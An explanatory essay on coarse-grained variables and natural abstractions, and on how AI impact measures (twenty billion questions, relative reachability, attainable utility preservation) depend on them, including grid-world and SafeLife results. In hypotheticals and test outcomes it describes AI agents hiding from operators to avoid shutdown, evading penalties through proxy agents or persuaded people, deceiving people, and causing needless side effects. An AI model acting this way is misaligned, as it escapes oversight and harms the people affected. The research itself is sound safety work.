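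In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up in roughly the same direction, but each rod looks the same when turned end to end. If an observer recorded the direction as an arrow, the arrowhead would be at either end at random. The observer should drop the distinction between the two ends, because a line without an arrowhead would predict just as well.

Observers who need another variable may have several to choose from. If they already know the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, they can add either its temperature or its number of molecules, because each then determines the other. The dynamics determines which microstates belong together, but not which instrument observers must use to tell the groups apart.

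Different observers of one system can therefore end up with different variables. This is what happens in the Ehrenfest model with 40 molecules and q = 1/2:

| Starting variable | Final variable |
|---|---|
| Which chamber holds more molecules, or whether they are tied | The total count |
| The position of molecule 1 | The position of molecule 1 |
| The parity of the total count | A constant |

An observer who wants to predict which chamber will be fuller needs the exact count. One who tracks the position of molecule 1 needs no other variable, because that position is already closed. One who tracks parity can't predict it at this value of q. Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions", and none of these observers has made a mistake in choosing what to track.

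### Predictive efficiency

They do offer a way to compare descriptions. This is predictive efficiency, the ratio mentioned earlier, which they take from A. Jay Palmer:

efficiency = I(past; future) / H(causal state)

For the cubic centimetre of argon described earlier, this gives 0.87 for the internal energy over a millisecond and 0.5 for the microstate over a nanosecond. The gap is wider over equal times:

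| Description | Efficiency over a nanosecond | Efficiency over a millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | nearly 1 | 0.87 |
| Microstate | 0.5 | nearly 0 |

Shalizi and Moore say that a coarse-grained description emerges from a detailed one if it makes prediction more efficient. Crutchfield suggested the term "submergence" for cases where coarse-graining makes prediction less efficient.

These numbers depend on the time scale the observer chooses as well as on the gas. The observer can use predictive efficiency to rank descriptions at a given time scale, but not to choose the time scale.

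### Does autonomy justify a coarse-graining?

Philosophers of physics disagree about what justifies discarding detail. The usual answer, that instruments are imprecise, makes the arrow of time seem to result from the limits of our measurements, because entropy rises only in the coarse-grained description.

The philosopher Katie Robertson therefore proposed a different justification, which te Vrugt discusses. In Robertson's view, a coarse-graining is legitimate because it reveals autonomous large-scale dynamics, whose irreversibility is then a real feature of the world. She doubts that advances in microscopy would change the choice of coarse-graining.

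te Vrugt accepts this account of irreversibility and thinks it is more useful than Robertson does. Robertson didn't expect the criterion to help physicists find new coarse-grainings. te Vrugt replies that they already use it whenever they choose conserved quantities and the slow variables that come from broken symmetries.

But te Vrugt denies that every coarse-graining needs this justification. Engineers simulate only the large eddies in a turbulent flow because their computers are too slow, not because those eddies are autonomous. They would track smaller eddies if they had faster computers, whereas physicists would keep using temperature even if they had better microscopes. Similarly, cosmologists put the average density of matter into Einstein's equations, although the equations are nonlinear and averaging first can give a different answer from averaging last.

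te Vrugt draws a corresponding distinction between the results. The irreversibility of heat flow is a consequence of autonomous dynamics. The errors in a simulation of large eddies are just errors, even though they too appear only after coarse-graining.

On this view, people can choose any variables they like, but the system determines whether those variables obey a closed law. For example, density and flow are the standard variables for a liquid. In a liquid that is turning into a glass, the effect of their past values on how they change doesn't fade, because the square of a slow density fluctuation is also slow, and the standard variables don't include it.

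### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Shalizi and Moore admit that they can't explain why some variables are useful across so many systems. Temperature is useful for nearly every material, but the direction of the rods in a liquid crystal doesn't help describe a magnet. If the choice were mostly up to observers, it would be odd for people working on such different systems to keep choosing temperature.

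Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a much broader claim about this kind of agreement. According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against it, the hypothesis is that the world has relatively low-dimensional summaries on which a wide variety of minds would converge. It combines a claim about physics with two claims about minds:

- For most physical systems, a small summary contains all the information that is relevant far away.
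- Everyday human concepts, such as "tree", are summaries of this kind.
- Other minds, including AI systems, learn much the same ones.

Alignment researchers are interested because an AI system that shared people's concepts would be easier to understand and to instruct.

A gas shows why minds of very different ability might agree on which variables to use. Anyone who knows the gas's energy and number of molecules can give a bell-shaped distribution of likely velocities for one particular molecule an hour from now. A far more intelligent forecaster can't do better without knowing the starting state almost perfectly and calculating every collision.

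Wentworth also argues from how people learn words. A one-megabyte image has eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and vastly more ways to sort them into dogs and everything else. Yet people can learn the word "dog" from a handful of examples, so the learner and the speaker must already have noticed the same category. This is good evidence that humans converge on the same categories, but it is weaker evidence about other minds, because humans have similar brains.

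### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's best-known mathematical argument for the claim about physics is *The Telephone Theorem*. It models the world on the party game in which people whisper a message along a line. M₀ is the original message, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the later versions, each depending only on the one before. The "messages" could also be layers of air around a hot toaster, or the microstates of a gas at successive times.

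In the long run, the only information about M₀ that survives is information carried by a deterministic constraint. This means a pair of functions for which

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁)

with certainty. If every player passed on exactly as many words as they heard, for example, the number of words would survive even if the words themselves didn't.

The proof has three steps:

1. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can only fall as n increases, because no player can learn more about the original than the previous player's message contained.
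2. Mutual information can't go below zero, so it must level off. Late steps therefore lose almost nothing.
3. If a step loses nothing at all, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ must give the same probabilities for M₀ whenever they occur together. Let f and g be the rules that turn each message into those probabilities. Their values always agree, so they form a deterministic constraint, and they contain everything that either message reveals about M₀.

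*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) proves a result like the third step for any variables with finitely many values. For such variables, it also follows that if every combination of the two messages is possible, a lossless step can't carry any information about M₀. Under steady noise, the information about M₀ therefore shrinks toward zero. If each player passes on a single bit and gets it wrong 1% of the time, about 0.013 bits remain after 100 players, and about a billionth of a bit after 500.

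Wentworth points out a loophole in the constraint, which needs to be exact only in the limit. Information can therefore survive noise if there are enough copies. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 millimetre per cut. After 20 generations there are about a million strings, and a typical one is off by 4.5 millimetres. But the errors mostly cancel in their average length, which stays within about 1 millimetre of the original however many generations follow.

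A commenter on the post calls the mathematics close to tautological. The function f in the proof is just a list of probabilities for M₀, so of course it is enough to predict M₀. Wentworth would like to replace that list with something simple, such as a pressure or an average, but the theorem gives no general way to do so. The commenter also notes that the theorem concerns what distant layers reveal about a fixed M₀, so it doesn't show that someone predicting distant events can ignore most details of a nearby object.

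The theorem can also select the wrong variable. In the Ehrenfest model with q = 1, the only information about the start that survives is parity, which alternates forever while the imbalance fades. With q = 1/2, no information about the start survives. Most of the slow variables people use would also fade eventually, so they don't count as permanent information.

But the theorem may not rule out anything if a system has no randomness. When each microstate determines both the next one and the previous one, the whole microstate is a deterministic constraint. Wentworth's gas example avoids this problem by relying on quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies.

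### Abstractions as redundant information

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth starts from a different intuition, that the speed of a spinning gear is a good summary because one can determine it from any small patch of the gear. To find such information in general, one can repeatedly pick a part of the system at random, discard its state, and draw a new state from the probabilities given all the other parts. The gear's speed survives because the other patches still contain enough information to determine it, while the exact vibration of a single atom is soon lost.

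In a comment on *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, Wentworth explains that what survives redrawing corresponds to modes with an eigenvalue of 1. Natural abstractions are then quantities conserved by the redrawing process, not by the physical motion. For the Ising grid, redrawing one spin at a time is the same as the spin-flipping rule described earlier. On an infinite grid, the direction in which most spins point survives forever below the critical temperature, but nothing survives forever above it.

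A theorem about infinite systems needn't hold even approximately for a large finite one, which matters here because the world contains only finitely many dogs and trees. Suppose 10,000 people have measured a stick, each with a typical error of 1 millimetre. Someone then randomly draws a new length for the stick given the measurements, draws new measurements given that length, and keeps repeating both steps. Each round shifts the average measurement by about 0.014 millimetres in a random direction, so the total drift is about 0.14 millimetres after 100 rounds and 14 millimetres after a million. The original length is eventually lost unless there are infinitely many measurements, in which case it is never lost.

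Based on this work, Wentworth called the claim about physics "basically proven", but noted that the size of the summary still needed attention. That is a large omission, because a summary almost as detailed as the system would be useless. Wentworth has since accepted that a deterministic constraint needn't be low-dimensional, and that extending the results to finite systems was harder than expected.

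### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work deals with finite systems directly. A latent is a variable, Λ, that someone infers instead of observing. For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, it is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

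A coin has an unknown bias. If X₁ and X₂ are single tosses, the bias mediates between them, but one toss isn't enough to determine it. If X₁ and X₂ are separate runs of 500 tosses, either run is enough to estimate the bias to within about two percentage points, so the bias is approximately natural.

Information theorists studied both conditions long before this. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes how Gács and Körner looked for the largest variable that can be determined from each part alone, while Wyner looked for the smallest factor that explains why the parts are related. The two approaches agree only in the rare case where the shared variable explains the whole relationship. For example, two bits that match 90% of the time have 0.53 bits of mutual information, but all four combinations of their values are possible, so only a constant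 can be determined from each bit alone, and the bits have no exact natural latent.

If a natural latent exists, it is unique apart from relabelling. Suppose Alice uses a variable A that each part determines, and Bob uses a variable B that mediates between the parts. Once B is known, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂. But A is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so given B, it must be independent of itself. This is possible only if A is constant given B, which means that B determines A.

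Wentworth and David Lorell apply this to communication in *Natural Latents* (2025). Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but have different theories of them. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, any variable Bob uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ must determine her concept, so a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the natural latent conditions are necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. They don't prove that Alice and Bob will find the translation, or that either will use natural latents.

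The two parts can also be one system at two times. In the two-well chain, suppose X₁ and X₂ are the particle's states ten steps apart. The starting well mediates between them almost perfectly, because the particle's place within the well soon stops mattering. Redundancy is less exact, because the particle has a 5% chance of ending up in the other well, so the later state leaves 0.27 bits of uncertainty about the starting well. If crossings were a hundred times rarer, it would leave only 0.006 bits. At the original crossing rate, though, states 1,000 steps apart are almost independent, and there is nothing left for a latent to explain. The answer again depends on a time scale that someone has to choose.

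Exact natural latents are rare, so the theory depends on how well it tolerates small errors. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that uniqueness still holds approximately. For example, if each condition fails by at most 0.01 bits, knowing B leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about A.

An earlier definition allowed Λ to contain irrelevant noise, which makes such latents easier to find in data but gives weaker guarantees. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell tried to prove that whenever an approximate latent of this kind exists, so does a noiseless one, with errors at most nine times as large. According to an update to the post introducing *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw. They couldn't repair it, but they published a new proof in August 2026.

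### Who chooses the parts?

All of these results begin with a division of the world into parts, and a different division can change the answer. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two records of the same coin toss. They share one bit, which is a natural latent. But one could also describe the system, without losing any information, by the first record and whether the two records match. They always match, so the second variable is a constant and the two variables share no information.

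Wentworth replies that physics strongly favors some divisions over others. Objects mostly affect their immediate surroundings, so it makes sense to divide the world into local patches rather than mix distant ones together. This rules out many artificial examples. But physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is a reasonable description even though it mixes information from the whole group.

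The size of the parts also matters. A single atom isn't enough to tell whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't a natural latent over individual atoms. "Dog" works better as a latent over larger pieces, especially if they contain DNA. Wentworth would like a condition that applies to most small samples of an object, but the obvious version fails. Information can be spread over many parts so that no single part contains any of it, as with the parity of a row of cells.

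### Do useful abstractions depend on goals?

Even observers who agree on the parts may want different information. Suppose a safe's combination is written on a slip of paper in a drawer. Hardly anything elsewhere depends on the combination and no other object reveals it, so it isn't a natural abstraction, but a burglar needs it. *Abstractions are not Natural* objects to the hypothesis on the similar ground that abstractions depend on the observer.

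Wentworth accepts that people can change which categories are useful, but argues that they usually have to change the world to do it. Minivans and pickup trucks form two clear groups because manufacturers build few vehicles in between. If manufacturers filled the gap, the groups would merge for every observer, but nobody can merge them just by looking at the same vehicles differently. Similarly, a visitor from another planet would have to learn the laws that people actually follow.

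There is little proof that different minds will converge. Ziyin and Chuang explain a theorem about deep linear networks, which are much simpler than the networks in modern AI systems. It shows that two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data, learn the same internal representation up to a rotation. But most of the best possible solutions don't match in this way. The agreement comes from the training method, stochastic gradient descent, so it is weak evidence about minds that learn by some other method. Ziyin and Chuang also find at least six ways the agreement can fail.

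Wentworth and Lorell give a more general reason to expect convergence. An agent with limited memory often can't tell in advance what it will need to predict, so it should keep the smallest summary that covers everything potentially relevant. Where a natural latent exists, it is that summary. They present this as an intuition about what such agents will tend to do, not as a theorem. It is most persuasive for agents with many different tasks. An agent that already knows its only task is to open a particular safe should remember the combination and doesn't need a general summary.

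## How would an impact measure use coarse-grained variables?

The designers of an impact measure have to choose its variables before the AI system acts, because the size of the penalty depends on them. Armstrong and Levinstein propose giving the system the goal of maximising

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Without the penalty, a powerful system told to filter spam from one account might shut down the whole internet. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have a maximum that the system can easily get close to, so that no extra success could make up for a large penalty.

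### Compared with what?

R also needs a baseline, and they use the world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine that the switch-on signal has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. R then compares how probable various futures are if the signal gets through with how probable they are if it doesn't. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that people outside couldn't see whether it was running and its mere presence wouldn't change their behavior.

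*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as a common baseline in later work too, but there are others. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note that comparing the world with its starting state would penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world where the agent never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. If a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the rubbish, the intact vase is a lasting difference from the baseline, so the robot has a reason to collect its reward and then throw the vase away.

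They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. This baseline has its own weakness, according to Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

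The weight μ is also hard to set. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it in small steps. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and become dangerous on the next, without passing through a useful range.

### Twenty billion questions

This comparison would be useless with microstates. An exact microstate either contains a running AI or doesn't, so the two distributions don't overlap, however harmless the AI is. Coarse-graining makes them comparable, because the same air pressure in Dhaka can occur whether the AI is on or off.

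Armstrong and Levinstein call their version "twenty billion questions". Besides the air pressure in Dhaka, their examples of variables include the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of such variables.

The variables work as tripwires. Hardly anyone cares about the brightness of the South Pole for its own sake, but an AI that was taking over the world's industry would probably disturb something on a long and varied list of such variables, even if its designers hadn't anticipated that plan. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that people would consider the moon's disappearance a huge impact, mostly because of its effects on things they do care about.

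Nobody has to measure all these variables, because the AI only estimates how their probabilities depend on whether it is on. Their definitions can also be rough: "Shanghai prices" could mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, as long as the definition is the same whether the AI is on or off. But the list must exclude variables that make it obvious whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. The whole county's consumption might vary enough to mask the AI's share.

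The list doesn't follow any of the criteria discussed so far. Io's rotation is extremely steady, while stock prices are hard to predict from their own past, and there is no reason to think the whole collection is closed. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on variety instead. They acknowledge that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the list has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

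### A breakfast that swings an election

Chaos remains a problem even with a list of large-scale variables. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

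They solve this by comparing probabilities in advance. If nobody could have predicted how the apricots would affect the vote, Alice's chance of winning was about the same with the AI on or off, so the election adds almost nothing to R. If the AI knew that apricots would make Alice win and served them for that reason, her chance would be much higher with the AI on, and R would be large.

The doubling map shows how much this depends on the AI's knowledge. Suppose an AI knows the first 20 binary digits of x, and one of its actions flips the 30th. After 29 steps, that digit will have become the first digit of x, so the action will have a large effect. But the AI doesn't know the digit's original value, so it gives the digit a 50% chance of being 1 whether or not it acts, and the penalty is zero. An AI that knew the first 30 digits would see the probability go from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, and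 would receive the largest possible penalty for the same action.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, worry that an AI that forecasts very well would therefore have a strong incentive to do nothing. The AI needs to predict side effects to avoid them, so they don't want to make it worse at prediction. They suggest averaging the probabilities over all disturbances that don't come from the AI, which would hide most chaotic effects. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this in practice.

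It also matters whether one averages before or after comparing the two worlds. Naiff and Goel restate the twenty billion questions using, as one possible choice, the expected size of the largest change in any feature:

R = E[maxᵢ |Zᵢ(on) − Zᵢ(off)|]

Suppose a feature is chaotic enough to act like a fair coin, with separate tosses in the two worlds. Its probability of being 1 is the same in both, so comparing probabilities gives zero. But the tosses differ half the time, so the expected absolute difference is 1/2. With 30 such features, at least one will almost certainly differ, and R is nearly 1 even if the AI has no predictable effect on anything. This version loses the protection against chaos that the original was meant to provide.

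### A test with thirty variables

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest one formula for the twenty billion questions. Let z be a complete set of answers, one for every variable on the list. Each z corresponds to one cell of the coarse-graining, and

R = max over z of |P(z | on) − P(z | off)|

So R is the largest change in the probability of any single cell. This seems reasonable, but it fails in a simple case.

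Suppose the list has 30 independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the AI is off. Each of the 2^30 cells (about a billion) then has probability 2^-30. If the AI forces the first variable to be 1, half of the cells become impossible and the others become twice as likely. Each cell's probability changes by only 2^-30, so R is about one billionth, even though the AI completely controls one of the variables.

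A better measure is the total variation distance, which adds up the changes over all the cells and halves the result:

R = ½ Σ |P(z | on) − P(z | off)|

In the example, this gives ½ × 2^30 × 2^-30 = 1/2. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of cells, such as the set in which the first variable is 1. A third option is to add up the changes in each variable's own probability of being 1. The table compares all three.

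| Variables forced to 1 | Largest change in one cell | Total variation distance | Sum over single variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.999999 | 10 |
| 30 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 15 |

In this example, adding variables weakens the penalty in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. They expected each extra variable to make it harder for an AI to find a loophole, because it would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. But adding one irrelevant coin toss to the list halves the penalty for forcing the first variable. With a billion variables, an AI could fix all but 30 of them and still have an R of about one billionth. Real variables aren't independent coin tosses, but a long list of noisy ones would still make every cell extremely improbable. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their formula might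 work.

Total variation distance fixes this problem, but it can't exceed 1, so an AI that has forced ten variables can force the other twenty with almost no increase in the distance. The sum keeps growing as the AI forces more variables, but it doesn't measure relationships between them. If the AI makes two coins always match, while each still lands heads half the time, the sum is zero and the total variation distance is 1/2. Listing the same variable twice also doubles its contribution to the sum.

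### The list still decides the answer

With total variation distance, adding variables at least never lowers R, because splitting cells into smaller ones can only reveal differences that had cancelled out. But R can still be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which variables are listed. If the only variable is a constant, R is 0 even if the AI destroys a city. With the full microstate, R is 1 even if the AI does nothing. Adding a single variable that records whether the AI's cooling fan is running can also raise R to 1.

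Physically sensible variables can be bad choices too. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some possible reactions release a small amount of toxic waste, and others release a larger amount of something harmless, such as oxygen, so the penalty favours the toxic reactions. Mass is about as robust as a variable can be, but here it groups together outcomes that people want to distinguish.

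Naiff and Goel discuss an example of Armstrong's that poses the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing every human would count as trivial by comparison. The positions of planets are natural macrovariables, and the AI in this example can predict the change, so a measure that compares probabilities would still count it.

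Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals tries to do without a list of this kind. They imagine someone in nineteenth-century London who left no trace that anyone could find today. If we can't tell whether this person existed, their impact was probably very low. To apply this to an AI, one could take a random sample of all the data about the world in 50 years' time. The measure is the fraction of the data that an ideal reasoner would need to tell, with odds of about ten to one, whether the AI had been on. (As a penalty, the measure has to be reversed, because a smaller fraction means a larger impact.)

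An AI that had transformed the world would have left traces almost everywhere, so a tiny sample of data would be enough to detect the change. This approach resembles Wentworth's idea that natural abstractions are information found in many separate parts of the world. It has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide how to divide the world into pieces of data before sampling them.

### Relative reachability

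An impact measure can compare what an agent is still able to do in the world, rather than features of the world. On this view, a broken vase matters because nobody can get back to a world where it is intact.

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state s as

reach(s; y) = max E[γⁿ]

where n is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to y, and the maximum is over all the ways it could behave. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes slow routes count for less. If γ is 1, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever getting there.

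One could penalise the agent for making the baseline state harder to reach. But if the agent has broken one vase, that state is already out of reach, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing. Relative reachability therefore considers every state. If s is the current state, s′ is the baseline and there are N states in total, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0)

with the sum taken over all states y. This is the average loss of reachability. The maximum with zero means that making states easier to reach costs nothing.

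For example, suppose a room contains ten vases. The agent can break them but not mend them, and can otherwise move around freely. Take γ as 1, and let the baseline be a room with every vase intact. Breaking one vase rules out half of all the states, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking two vases rules out three quarters of the states, and breaking all ten rules out 99.9%. These are the same numbers as for total variation distance with forced variables. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from ten, but the first adds about as much to the penalty as the other nine together.

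The result also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the description of the room also records whether anyone has ever stepped on each floorboard. Nobody can undo a first step, so walking onto a new board rules out half of the states and incurs the same penalty as breaking a vase. If the description leaves out the vases, breaking them incurs no penalty. Because the formula treats all states equally, the programmer's choice of description determines which losses count.

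Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about some states than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a list of goals. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect to collect in total if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

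penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

They call the method attainable utility preservation. The agent doesn't actually pursue these extra, or auxiliary, goals. It does its own task, with reward r, and tries not to change how well it could pursue them:

r(s, a) − λ penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

λ plays the same role as μ. The scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the result independent of the units of reward. Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the floor clean and making widgets, and could collect 10 points on either if it did nothing now. Spilling paint would lower the cleaning score to 4 and leave the widget score at 10. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20, so the robot loses 6λ/20 = 0.3λ.

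Unlike relative reachability, this measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down if it does nothing. The agent would be better able to pursue almost any goal if it hid from them than if it were shut down, so a measure that penalised only losses would not penalise hiding.

Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures have the same general form:

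d(s; s′) = Σ wᵢ f(Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s))

Here Vᵢ(s) is the value of state s according to goal i, wᵢ is that goal's weight, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. Relative reachability has one goal for each state, which is to reach that state. Attainable utility preservation allows any goals, and Turner and colleagues don't require the correct one to be among them. They argue that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so it will probably affect some goal on the list even if the designers left out the one they cared about.

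Unlike a list of features, measures of ability concern what the agent itself can do. An agent might therefore avoid the penalty on gaining power by building a second agent that it doesn't control, or by persuading a person to act for it. Naiff and Goel point out that this wouldn't work against the twenty billion questions, because the air pressure in Dhaka is the same variable whoever changes it.

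### Is the state of the world the wrong thing to measure?

Turner thinks measures based on features start from a mistake. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), posted under his pseudonym, he argues that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change but wouldn't matter to us, while being locked in a room involves very little physical change and matters a lot.

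Turner also argues that our sense of impact doesn't depend on how we divide up the world. A $20,000 bonus feels equally significant whether or not you remember that everything consists of atoms. But someone who starts to doubt whether anything has value may no longer know what counts as a big event. Turner thinks such doubts shouldn't affect our sense of impact if impact were mainly about the state of the world.

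These examples are good evidence about what people mean by impact, but they don't remove the need for a coarse-graining. Turner partly acknowledges this when he says that the description has to be able to represent what you care about. Under a description that put every possible world in one cell, no event would have any impact. But having to represent what you care about is a weaker requirement than having to find the one correct list of variables. If two descriptions both represent a person's goals, they should agree about how much an event affects that person.

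The measure then depends on the goals. A commenter on the post objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts before it could tell which actions had a high impact on people. Turner replied that the theory explains why people find events impactful and isn't yet a design for an AI. Another commenter pointed out that slightly wrong auxiliary goals may do little harm, but an AI that maximises a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

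Wentworth raised a different problem in the comments. People's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things may not exist. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI preserves that person's ability to believe the ghosts are happy, it may have a reason to deceive the person. If it must preserve the ghosts' actual happiness, it isn't clear what it should do. Turner agreed and added that an AI might distract a driver who was about to notice a cliff ahead, because noticing it would lower the driver's estimate of what they could still achieve.

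### Do many goals lead back to natural abstractions?

Perhaps nobody has to choose the goals carefully. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth argues that averaging over many goals would pick out natural abstractions automatically. In a large world, most things are far from any given event, so most goals mainly concern distant things. Only a little information about the event reaches those things, so a measure that averages over many goals should respond mainly to that information.

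The Ehrenfest model offers a way to test this, with distance in time instead of space. Take 40 molecules and q = 1/2, and suppose that a goal assigns an independent random value to each of the trillion or so microstates. The goal pays out the value of whichever microstate the gas is in at some later time. Now compare two interventions:

- Move two molecules from the left chamber to the right. This changes the imbalance by 4.
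- Swap a molecule on the left with one on the right. This leaves the imbalance unchanged.

Wentworth is right about which effects last. Each intervention changes the expected payouts, and after 200 steps about 99.9% of the average squared change comes from the positions of single molecules, the slowest variables in the model.

But the two interventions have exactly the same average effect over all such goals at every later time. Each puts two molecules in the opposite chamber, the model treats all molecules and both chambers alike, and the random goals don't favour any microstate. The average therefore gives no special importance to the total count, the variable most people would choose. If every goal depended only on the count, the swap would have no effect at all. Someone has to rule out goals that distinguish between identical molecules, just as someone had to choose relabelling from the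 model's symmetries.

Random goals seem more sensible in computer experiments because the programmers have already left molecular detail out of the states. In the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, each auxiliary goal assigns a random number to every state, but the states only describe things such as where the agent and a crate are. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained a network to compress the agent's view of a more complex game into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The network's coarse-graining therefore determined what the agent tried to preserve.

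Krakovna doubts that any measure can avoid such choices. In an interview on AXRP (2021), she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Her interviewer had asked how an ordinary side effect on the weather differs from deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city. Comparing probabilities would distinguish an accidental change from a deliberate one, but it wouldn't distinguish steering a hurricane into a city from an equally deliberate and predictable change in the weather over an empty ocean, unless the variables, goals or weights gave the city more importance.

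*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents that do office work, leaves the choice of variables to a contract. The parties agree on a list of systems outside the agent, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. An action, such as sending an email, has a side effect if it changes the probabilities of what happens next to something on the list, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't undo the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. The agent's private reasoning can't count as a side effect.

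## What have tests shown about which features to check?

The first tests of impact penalties used games so small that researchers hardly had to choose which features to check. Krakovna and colleagues used grid worlds in which an agent moves among a few objects, so a complete description of the world is little more than a list of positions. They combined several penalties with several baselines, ran each combination 20 times, and scored the results from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the desired one.

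In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, relative reachability scored 0. The agent knocked the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating the sushi, because eating it is irreversible.

In another world, the agent has to move a box out of its way and can push it either to the side or into a corner, where it gets stuck. A penalty for making the baseline state unreachable scored 0, because both pushes do that. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation scored close to 1, because they also count the other possibilities that a stuck box rules out. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both measures avoided the unsafe behaviour in all three main test worlds.

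These experiments provide more evidence about baselines than about features. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight of each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which nobody could do outside a test. The exact calculation requires comparing every pair of states, so it isn't feasible in worlds much larger than these.

### A learned feature in SafeLife

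SafeLife is a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around a large grid creating and destroying cells, and can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) and wrote that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

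Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation there in 2020. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and green cells did not affect its reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

The only auxiliary goal was to increase a number that a network produced by compressing the agent's view. The network was trained on pictures collected during random wandering and learned to reconstruct them roughly from that number, with no indication that green cells mattered.

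They compared this goal with two simpler alternatives. One used a random weighted sum of a blurred picture as the auxiliary goal. The other had no auxiliary goal and penalised the number of cells that differed from their starting state. The table shows side effects as a percentage of those caused by an agent with no penalty.

| Task | Learned number | Random weighted sum | Count of changed cells |
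|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | slight reduction | low, but less reward |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | slightly above 63% | lower, but less reward |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about 100% | much lower, but less reward |
| Building while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 52% | usually earned no reward |

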